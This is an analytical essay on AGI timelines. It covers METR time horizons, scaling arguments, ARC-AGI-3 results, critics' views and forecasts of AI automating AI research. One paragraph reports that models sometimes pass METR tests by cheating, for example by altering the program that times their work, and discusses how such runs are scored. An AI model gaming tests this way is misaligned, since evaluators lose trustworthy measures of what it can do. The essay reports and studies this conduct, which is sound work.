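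LEAP's definition of AGI requires a system that beats strong professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. FrontierMath covers only a small part of one such occupation, with problems whose answers a computer can check automatically. AI reached 94 percent on it more than three years before Todd expected, which was strong evidence that he had underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics. It was much weaker evidence about progress in the work of a lawyer or a hospital manager, where nobody has an answer key. And because AI already scores 94 percent on FrontierMath, the test can measure almost no further progress.

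Since 2022, the professional forecasters and the LEAP panel have mostly underestimated what AI can do, so they should predict earlier dates in their next forecasts. If time horizons keep doubling at the present rate through 2027, a panel that put AGI at 2050 partly because it expected the doubling to slow after 2026 will have to choose an earlier date. How much earlier depends on whether the same methods will also work on the tasks that the benchmarks leave out.

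## The case that current methods lead to AGI within a few years

The experts who expect AGI soonest mostly argue from trends. AI has improved steadily for years as companies have put more computing power, money and research into it, and these experts see no reason for the improvement to stop just short of AGI. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Computing power, algorithms and spending will keep growing for several more years.
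2. Measured ability rises steadily as they grow.
3. The rise will continue until AI can do tasks that take people months.
4. AGI needs nothing that lies outside this trend.

### Adding up orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He counted progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power counts as much as ten times the hardware. Aschenbrenner estimated that computing power and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute was growing roughly tenfold a year.

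Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. By the end of 2027 he expected another three to six orders of magnitude, with five as his best guess. He also expected separate gains from "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or room to reason step by step. He argued that a second jump of that size would take AI from the high-school student to a system that could do an AI researcher's job, which made AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

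Adding up the factors of ten is reasonable, but the last step relies on an analogy between models and people. Nobody knows how many factors of ten separate a good student from a good researcher, and a model that passes a student's exams may not have the student's other abilities.

Much of what Aschenbrenner expected has happened, though his date for AGI is still a year away. Reasoning models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) are both unhobblings in his sense. In March 2025 Todd made a similar argument based on four drivers of progress: training on large amounts of text, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer before answering, and building software around them that lets them act as agents. He expected all four to keep working through 2028, and in October 2026 he reported that so far they had.

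### How long the inputs can keep growing

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent on 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing and investment help predict the future, because hardware costs follow a fairly regular pattern and investors are risking their own money.

The same figures are also the strongest reason to doubt that the growth can last. If their spending kept growing 77 percent a year, the four companies would spend about $2.3 trillion in 2028 and $7.1 trillion in 2030, which is more than a fifth of current annual US GDP. Spending will have to slow before 2030 unless AI has made the economy much larger by then.

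*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024) estimated that by 2030 a company could probably train a model with about 10,000 times GPT-4's computing power, and that electricity and chip manufacturing would be the tightest constraints. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace a 10,000-fold increase takes between six and seven years, so growth would reach the limit around 2030. Megan Kinniment of METR also warned in 2025 that data shortages or technical bottlenecks could slow progress (Infobae, *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites*, 2025).

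Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written essays on AI and computing power, expects the slowdown sooner. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Part of his case concerns reinforcement learning, which drove much of the progress after 2024. Companies began with very little of it, so they could increase it many times over without spending much more in total. If it takes up 1 percent of a training budget, a company can multiply it by a hundred and only double the budget, but the next tenfold increase makes the whole budget more than five times larger. Ord also argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning yields little improvement for the computing power it uses, since a tenfold increase in it improved results only about as much as tripling the length of the model's reasoning.

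*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, makes the same prediction about reinforcement learning and expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It still treats the current rate as a sign that AGI is near, with a median estimate of about three years. Computing power is also not the only input. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an article in The Indian Express, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

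A ceiling around 2030 makes AGI unusually likely in the years before it and much less likely in each year after. If nobody knows how many more factors of ten AGI needs, the chance that it arrives in a given year depends on how quickly companies get through them. With fourfold growth a year, each factor of ten takes about 20 months. If growth fell to 1.4-fold a year, each would take nearly seven years, and the yearly chance of AGI would drop to about a quarter of its earlier level. Aschenbrenner called this "this decade or bust". Scott Alexander's forecast is similar, with the yearly chance dropping sharply after 2027.

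This reasoning matters less to someone who thinks AGI requires a new idea. But researchers need computing power to test ideas, so a shortage would probably slow them down too.

### How METR measures ability

METR's time horizon is the best-known evidence that ability rises steadily. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mainly in software and AI research, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the length of each task. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can be written as

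P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. A horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours. It means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 16 hours, and it may finish much sooner.

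No existing benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025, so METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from steps that take a programmer one second to research problems that take a day (Second Thoughts, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*). Most of the figures below come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are METR's original ones, from an older version of the tasks.

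| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | About 1 to 4.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours | About 2 to 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

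The horizon grew at least 240-fold in three years, doubling about every four and a half months. METR's first estimate, based on the years since 2019, was a doubling every seven months. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, allowed for some of this acceleration when she forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had a horizon half that long.

The error bars have grown along with the horizons. To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, and by early 2026 the best models could do nearly everything in the set. METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR insisted "extremely noisy" was meant literally. Harder tasks take a lot of work to make, partly because METR has to find out how long they take people. Timing two people on each of 50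 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work.

Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the latest acceleration was real. METR had also changed its tasks that January. The change made the trend steeper by lowering METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raising those for GPT-5 by 55 percent and Opus 4.5 by 11 percent (METR, 2026).

Nathan Witkin, the measure's harshest critic, argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people on contrived tasks, so we can learn almost nothing from the results. His complaint about the sample is a fair objection to the length of each horizon, but a weaker objection to the trend. If METR's testers were twice as slow as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same.

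A blogger's reanalysis supports this. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The blogger couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the error would differ between short and long tasks, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

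Doublings may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress from GPT-4 to o1 somewhat less impressive, because most of it fell in the easier range. It doesn't explain the progress since o1, which began above that range.

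METR released a new version with much longer tasks in November 2026. The accompanying paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some of them are still improving exponentially.

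### A second measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. It uses all the scores together to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. GPT-4 scored about 126, o1 142, GPT-5 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. Since 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year.

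The ECI has no natural unit, but it can be compared with METR's measure. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, in the models METR tested, a gain of about five ECI points went with a doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. The agreement between the two measures is reassuring, since the ECI doesn't depend on how long METR's testers took. But it isn't fully independent evidence, because both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark.

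### From hours to months

A person works about 167 hours in a month and 2,000 in a year. The time horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, so it has to double 3.4 times to reach a month of work and seven times to reach a year.

| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 14 months, in spring 2027 | 28 months, in summer 2028 |
| 7 months | 24 months, in early 2028 | 49 months, in spring 2030 |

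The forecast depends much more on the doubling time staying constant than on the starting point. If the true horizon in March 2026 was 2.3 times shorter than METR's figure, each date is later by about five months at the faster pace and eight at the slower. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven delays the working-year horizon by 21 months, and if the doubling stops, AI may never reach it. The trend has been steady, but that doesn't show it will continue once growth in spending and computing power slows. At the slower pace, AI reaches a working-year horizon in 2030, just when limits on power, chips and money are likely to slow that growth.

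It's also unclear which row of the table fits the months since March. Naam reports that Todd used a version of the ECI that Anthropic calculates for its own models to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Starting from 16 hours in March, doubling every seven months would give about 35 hours by November, and doubling every four months would give 64. The comparison is rough because the 16 hours was a lower bound and Todd's figure was converted from another scale.

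Many people prefer the 80 percent horizon because an employer would not keep someone who failed half the time. For Mythos that was 3.1 hours, about a fifth of the 50 percent figure. If both double at the same rate, using the 80 percent horizon delays every date in the table by nine or ten months at the faster pace and by about 17 at the slower. Solving METR's formula with those two figures gives a β of about 0.85, and the same curve then gives a 95 percent horizon of only half an hour, which would need five doublings to reach 16 hours. On this calculation, requiring higher reliability postpones AGI by about one to three years, as long as the horizons at higher reliability grow as fast as the 50 percent horizon.

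A model's measured horizon also depends on how METR scores cheating. Models sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for example by altering the program that times their work. METR has usually counted such runs as failures. Suppose that Mythos completed half of the 16-hour tasks honestly and passed another tenth by cheating. Counting those runs as successes would raise its chance of success at that length to 60 percent and, with the same β, its horizon to about 26 hours. But counting every such run as a failure may be too strict, since the model might have managed some of those tasks honestly. The scoring choice matters most for the longest tasks, which have so few results that a handful of runs can move the curve.

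### Tidy tasks and messy jobs

METR's older tasks come with clear instructions and can be scored automatically. METR acknowledged that they rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes that are hard to undo. Real jobs often involve all three, so a model with a time horizon of one working month on METR's tasks might still be unable to do a month of someone's job.

The best evidence on this comes from the AI companies' own research. Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task their AI could complete in that research with 80 percent success, and got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Some of that gap is expected, because METR measures a task by how long it takes generally skilled programmers. An expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster, so the same task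 counts as much shorter inside a company.

A constant 33-fold gap would only cause a delay of about 20 months, the time that five doublings take at the faster pace. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's published numbers partly support him. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 percent to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. If the tasks in these groups are treated as lasting about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a rough calculation with METR's formula shows the 50 percent horizon rising from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes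 to 16. So in real research, AI seems to be getting much better at completing long tasks some of the time, but barely better at completing short ones reliably.

That counts against the view that AI will soon replace researchers, because a person has to check an unreliable agent's work. But the curve is drawn from only two points, and the 80 percent figures lie well outside the range they cover. OpenAI's researchers have probably also given their agents harder jobs as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

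Agents' success depends on the type of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Epoch AI gave six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, some of its own real work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

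The argument is weakest for tasks that depend on judgment. Epoch AI found that the acceleration since 2024 was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can usually check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. For one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

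People who expect AGI soon can reply that AI was once hopeless at programming too, and that its judgment may be just a few years behind. That is possible, but the charts don't show it, because they mostly measure the work that AI companies have found easiest to train. Getting from a horizon of 2,000 hours to AGI requires assuming that the methods that taught AI to write code will also make it better at choosing a good research question or noticing that a client has asked for the wrong thing.

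## The case that further breakthroughs are needed

Critics of the near-term view reject that assumption. They disagree about which ability AI lacks, but their arguments share a form:

1. AGI needs ability X.
2. Current methods have not given AI this ability.
3. Scaling those methods will not supply it.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise, because both sides agree that present systems have gaps. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, expects AGI within a couple of years but says it will be "jagged", meaning superhuman at many tasks and poor at some basic ones, according to the trade magazine R&D World. Larger models have already closed many gaps that critics once pointed to, so critics need to explain why a particular remaining gap will stay open. The 76 percent of AAAI respondents who doubted that scaling would be enough may have had different gaps in mind from one another.

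### World models and planning

Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised about $1 billion to build the world models he thinks AI lacks. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun said that this method works well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed his remarks from The Korea Herald in *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

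No system could predict the movement of every leaf and reflection in a video of a busy street, so one that tries will devote much of its computation to details that don't matter. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns abstract representations that keep the essentials of a scene instead of reconstructing the details, as Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* explains. A system that can predict how a scene will change after each possible action can plan by choosing the action with the best predicted result.

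LeCun uses robots and cars as tests of AI. He said in Seoul that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, or a robot that can do a job without training for it. But the comparison leaves out the sixteen years or so that the teenager has already spent watching things move and bumping into them. LeCun could fairly reply that this is how people acquire a world model, but those years then count as training time.

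The larger difficulty with LeCun's argument is that AGI only has to do intellectual work, which doesn't include driving. He must also assume that intellectual work depends on the kind of understanding that driving requires. This is plausible for an engineer or a surgeon planning an operation, but much less so for a programmer. He also grants that language models are good at code and mathematics, which leaves open the possibility that they will help researchers find the design he is looking for.

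LeCun's view of language models has hardly changed. When AMI launched, Techniques de l'Ingénieur noticed a softer tone, with world models presented as a complement to language models. But by July he was explaining at a conference why he considers language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). His own approach has not yet faced a comparable test. In March he gave no date for AMI's first world model, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

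### Reasoning with symbols

Gary Marcus thinks the missing ability is reliable reasoning with symbols. A person who understands addition can add two numbers they have never seen together, because the rule applies to any numbers. Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks, which learn from examples, often fail on cases unlike those in their training. He wants hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

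He also argues that scaling laws are only observed regularities, which can stop holding, as Moore's law did. R&D World reports that in an October 2025 lecture he cited disappointment with Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as evidence. That evidence is weaker now, since the best score on Epoch AI's index kept rising at about the same rate after GPT-5. His complaint about unfamiliar cases doesn't depend on it, because a model can improve every year and still be unreliable on cases unlike its training data.

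OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is both the best evidence so far for Marcus's argument and the biggest problem for it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, found that Astra wrote down the rules of new games in its own compact shorthand and used it to plan its moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic world models. The finding supports his first premise, that AI needs symbols to do this sort of task well. But if the shorthand emerged from ordinary training, current methods supplied the missing ability and his third premise is wrong. If OpenAI added a special component for symbols, both premises hold. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so for now nobody outside OpenAI can tell which explanation is right.

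Marcus still doesn't think Astra is AGI. He expects it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

He has gained a notable ally in Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who wrote to him praising his long fight over the limitations of language models. R&D World presents this as a reversal, because Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually prove most effective. The two positions conflict less than that suggests, since someone can believe in such methods and still doubt that predicting human text is the right one.

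### Learning a new task from few examples

The AI researcher François Chollet has offered the clearest tests. He distinguishes having a skill from being able to acquire one. A model that has read millions of solved problems may be highly skilled and still be slow to learn anything new. ARC Prize, which he co-founded, therefore defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

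A task in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2, the first two versions of the test, consists of small coloured grids. The solver sees two to six pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that coloured blocks fall as if under gravity, or that everything disappears except the largest shape. Each task has a different rule, so memorising old ones doesn't help much.

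In May 2025 the best models scored about 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90 percent in July 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses simple turn-based games instead of grids to transform. The player gets no instructions and has to explore to work out how the game works and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 percent.

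Solving a level isn't enough for a high score. ARC Prize compares the number of actions the AI takes, *a*, with the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players, *h*, and scores each level as

score = min(1, (*h*/*a*)²)

ARC Prize's scoring method squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions, so an AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. One critic quoted in eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* said that ARC Prize had designed the method to produce low scores. Squaring makes progress look more sudden. A model that finished every level would raise its score from 7.8 percent to 62.7 percent by cutting its actions from 3.6 times the human number to 1.3 times.

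| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% (0.25% before ARC Prize revised it) |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's context management | September 2026 | 99.9% |

The last two rows describe the same model. On ARC Prize's standard setup, or "harness", a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider's version also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI quoted the 99.9 percent figure when it announced that Astra "saturates" the test (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). Some news coverage compared that number with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness,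 not the model* points out that the fair comparison is with 62.7 percent.

ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of custom harnesses. In an experiment with Duke University, Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness and scored 97.1 percent on a game the harness's designers knew, but 0 percent on one they didn't. Chollet objects that such harnesses contain human intelligence about the task. This objection applies less to OpenAI's adapter, which mostly lets the model remember its earlier thinking, as any human player can. Astra's 99.9 percent score is therefore decent evidence of what the model can do, but not of how it compares with rivals that ran without the same help.

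### What the ARC scores show

Believers in scaling can argue that these scores refute Chollet. Earlier in the year, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that the models often understood what a single action did but formed a wrong picture of the game as a whole. That failure went away within months, and by September Astra was using fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. Anyone who held that a language model could not learn an unfamiliar game efficiently was wrong.

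AI may instead have needed a breakthrough and quickly got one. OpenAI says only that Astra draws on years of research and "big bets" on several kinds of training, which could describe a new idea or a lot of work on old ones. Anthropic's Opus 5 had reached 30 percent about six weeks before Astra, so at least two companies were improving fast at the same time, perhaps with similar methods. This is some evidence against a single secret invention.

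The ARC-AGI tests may not measure general intelligence, and there is good evidence that the first version didn't. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles alone in about four hours, that solved roughly 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only 17 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. Nobody would call this model generally intelligent. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that scored 13 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks, at a tiny fraction of a cent per task.

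Astra's other results also suggest that its jump on ARC-AGI-3 did not come from a general ability to learn new tasks, which would probably have improved its scores nearly everywhere. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it the same overall score as GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it had got worse at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents (Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). OpenAI reports gains on its own selection of tests, including one on operating a computer, where the score rose from 65.7 to 72.6 percent (Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). That gain is real but much smaller than the jump on ARC-AGI-3.

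ARC Prize's own reading falls between the last two. It regards Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. ARC Prize had already said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it has not raised its standard in response to Astra.

Chollet had also told Fast Company beforehand that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In February he expected models to master the test in "about one year", and faster if the big companies trained for it directly, according to a post quoted in a forum thread under a comment by intenex. Models took about seven months on the more generous harness. Chollet then said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and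 moved his AGI forecast earlier, as Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports.

His response seems about right. The scores disprove a narrow claim about games with fixed rules and weaken the broader claim that AI cannot learn new tasks efficiently. They don't show whether AI can learn a new job, where the rules are vague and there is no clear signal that a task is complete.

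### Learning on the job

Memory accounted for the entire 37-point gap between Astra's two scores. It is also central to the argument that AI lacks continual learning, the ability to keep gaining lasting skills from experience after training.

A company trains a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, and normally stops adjusting them before release. After that, the model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can process at one time, but this doesn't change the weights, so the next conversation starts from the same place. Software can save notes and add them to the context window later, which helps much as a thorough diary would help someone with amnesia.

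In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that models' inability to learn on the job makes them much less useful than people would expect from their test scores. People are valuable at work largely because they absorb context, notice their own failures and get better with practice. A model may do a task fairly well on the first day and be no better at it six months later, however often its user corrects it. Patel guessed that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by about 2032.

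Patel still holds this diagnosis but now draws a different conclusion from it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026), he said that AI can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". He nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI will become good at AI research first and that this research will supply the missing abilities.

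Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar diagnosis in an October 2025 interview with Patel. He said useful, fully capable agents were about a decade away, and that one of several deficits in current agents is that they can't remember what someone tells them. R&D World reports that he has also said the best models solve complex mathematical problems but struggle with "some very dumb problems".

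Most benchmarks cannot test for continual learning, because the model starts every task afresh. Patel suggests measuring how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3 is a simple version of that test, and Astra passed it. More than two months later, Patel still listed new video games among the main areas where people differ from AI. He may have in mind games that run in real time and take a person many hours to learn, and if so, someone should test AI on games like that.

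It is less clear that continual learning needs a breakthrough. Longer context windows, better notes and occasional retraining on a customer's own records all use known methods, and together they might be good enough. The adapter shows how much remembering can help a model within one game, but Astra's memory only had to last until the end of the game, so the result doesn't show that a model can turn a year of experience into skill.

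### Learning from less data

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, sees a more fundamental problem. He told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while a second student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. In his view, the second student will probably have the better career, because whatever helped them learn so quickly will also help with other things.

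Sutskever argues that people have a better way of learning than AI does, and that finding it will take research. He accepts that evolution has prepared people to learn sight and movement quickly, since these matter to every animal. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He expected AI that learns as well as a person within five to 20 years.

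Some evidence supports his view that models' ability to learn has improved little. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared the training data of 2019 to 2026 with the model designs of the same period and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Companies seem to have improved their training data more than how well their models learn from it. But the same finding weakens the claim that scaling has reached its limit, since improving the data is a known method that still works.

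Needing many examples to learn also matters less for a machine than for a person, because a company has to teach a model law only once and can then run a million copies. But it is a serious weakness where examples are scarce, as with a rare disease or the habits of a particular firm.

Some AI researchers who don't share Sutskever's pessimism see the same risk. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel asked three of them for the most likely technical reason the world might still have no superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described AI that excels at everything people put into a benchmark but never generalises beyond it, with continual learning unsolved. He thought this unlikely, because he already sees some generalisation from reinforcement learning. John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, described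 a cycle that may repeat more often than anyone expects, in which each new model amazes people and then starts to feel dumb after a month or so.

### Missing pieces and an early date

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has long said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs. He has said that present systems lack continual learning and long-term planning, among other things, and LeCun could have given the same list. Yet Hassabis told Axios in May 2026 that he expected AGI by 2029 or 2030, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

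Hassabis evidently expects to find the missing pieces within three or four years. He leads one of the world's largest research groups, which gives him reason for confidence, but his company also competes for staff and investment, which gives him an incentive to sound confident. Hassabis, LeCun and Karpathy agree on much of what is missing, but their estimates of when AGI will arrive differ by years.

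Of these experts, only Chollet has moved his date because of a result on his own test. Patel moved his because he came to expect AI to do the research. Marcus has conceded that Astra is a real advance without conceding anything about AGI, and LeCun hasn't changed his position.

### Whether anyone can test the claim beforehand

Nobody can confirm in advance that AGI needs a breakthrough, because one more tenfold increase in scale might always be enough. Even the arrival of AGI might not settle the question. If a company reached AGI and kept its methods secret, believers in scaling would credit scale and their opponents would credit an undisclosed idea, much as they can now with Astra.

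A critic can make a narrower, testable claim by naming an ability, a test for it, the methods that count as current and a deadline. Marcus came close to this in a bet he made with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. The bet lists ten tasks for AI to do by the end of 2027, including learning a new video game within hours. In September 2026 Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them. If most are still undone at the deadline, the view that AGI was due by 2027 will look bad. If AI does most of them, Marcus will have lost on his own terms, though he could still say that AI needed a new idea to succeed.

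If AGI needs further breakthroughs, its arrival date depends on how many are missing and how often researchers find one. Suppose they find them one after another at random intervals, and AGI arrives as soon as they find the last. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024, so one rough guess at the average interval is seven years. It could be three years now that the field has far more money and people.

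| Ideas still missing | Chance of finding all within four years, at one every three years | At one every seven years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 74% | 44% |
| Two | 38% | 11% |
| Three | 15% | 2% |

These figures depend on the assumptions behind them. Researchers can look for several ideas at once, which would raise the chances, but turning a new idea into a working system can take years, which would lower them. Still, the table shows that Hassabis's forecast is reasonable if he is right that only one or two ideas are missing and they come quickly. Someone who is certain that AGI needs a breakthrough should still give a substantial chance to AGI by the end of 2030 if they think it needs only one, but a small chance if they think it needs three.

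## Whether AI that does AI research would speed up progress

Those chances assume that people keep finding new ideas at a steady rate. If AI took over the search, ideas might come much faster, and the number still missing would matter less. Among forecasters who largely agree about what present systems can do, the main disagreement is over whether AI would speed up the search in this way.

The dispute is about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software on a roughly fixed stock of computing hardware and progress accelerates as a result. The more common phrase, "recursive self-improvement", is looser. Naam points out that people use it for anything from AI that makes human researchers more productive to AI that improves itself without them.

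### The forecasts of late 2026

In the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gave a software intelligence explosion a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo gave it more than 50 percent. The two still agreed on a good deal, including that even Erdil's estimate is high enough to call for a plan.

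| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI fully automates AI research in 2027 | Slightly more likely than not |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Software intelligence explosion within three years | Over 50% |
| Ege Erdil | Same | 10–20% |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down | About one in three |
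| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Jack Clark | AI research with no human involved, by the end of 2028 | Over 60% |

Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke as a private citizen in the interview Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called his conclusion "reluctant" when he gave his forecast in May in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). Erdil's forecast of 2040 is earlier than the "2045 or later" he gave in 2025 for AI that can do everything a remote worker does, so he has moved his forecast earlier, as the others have.

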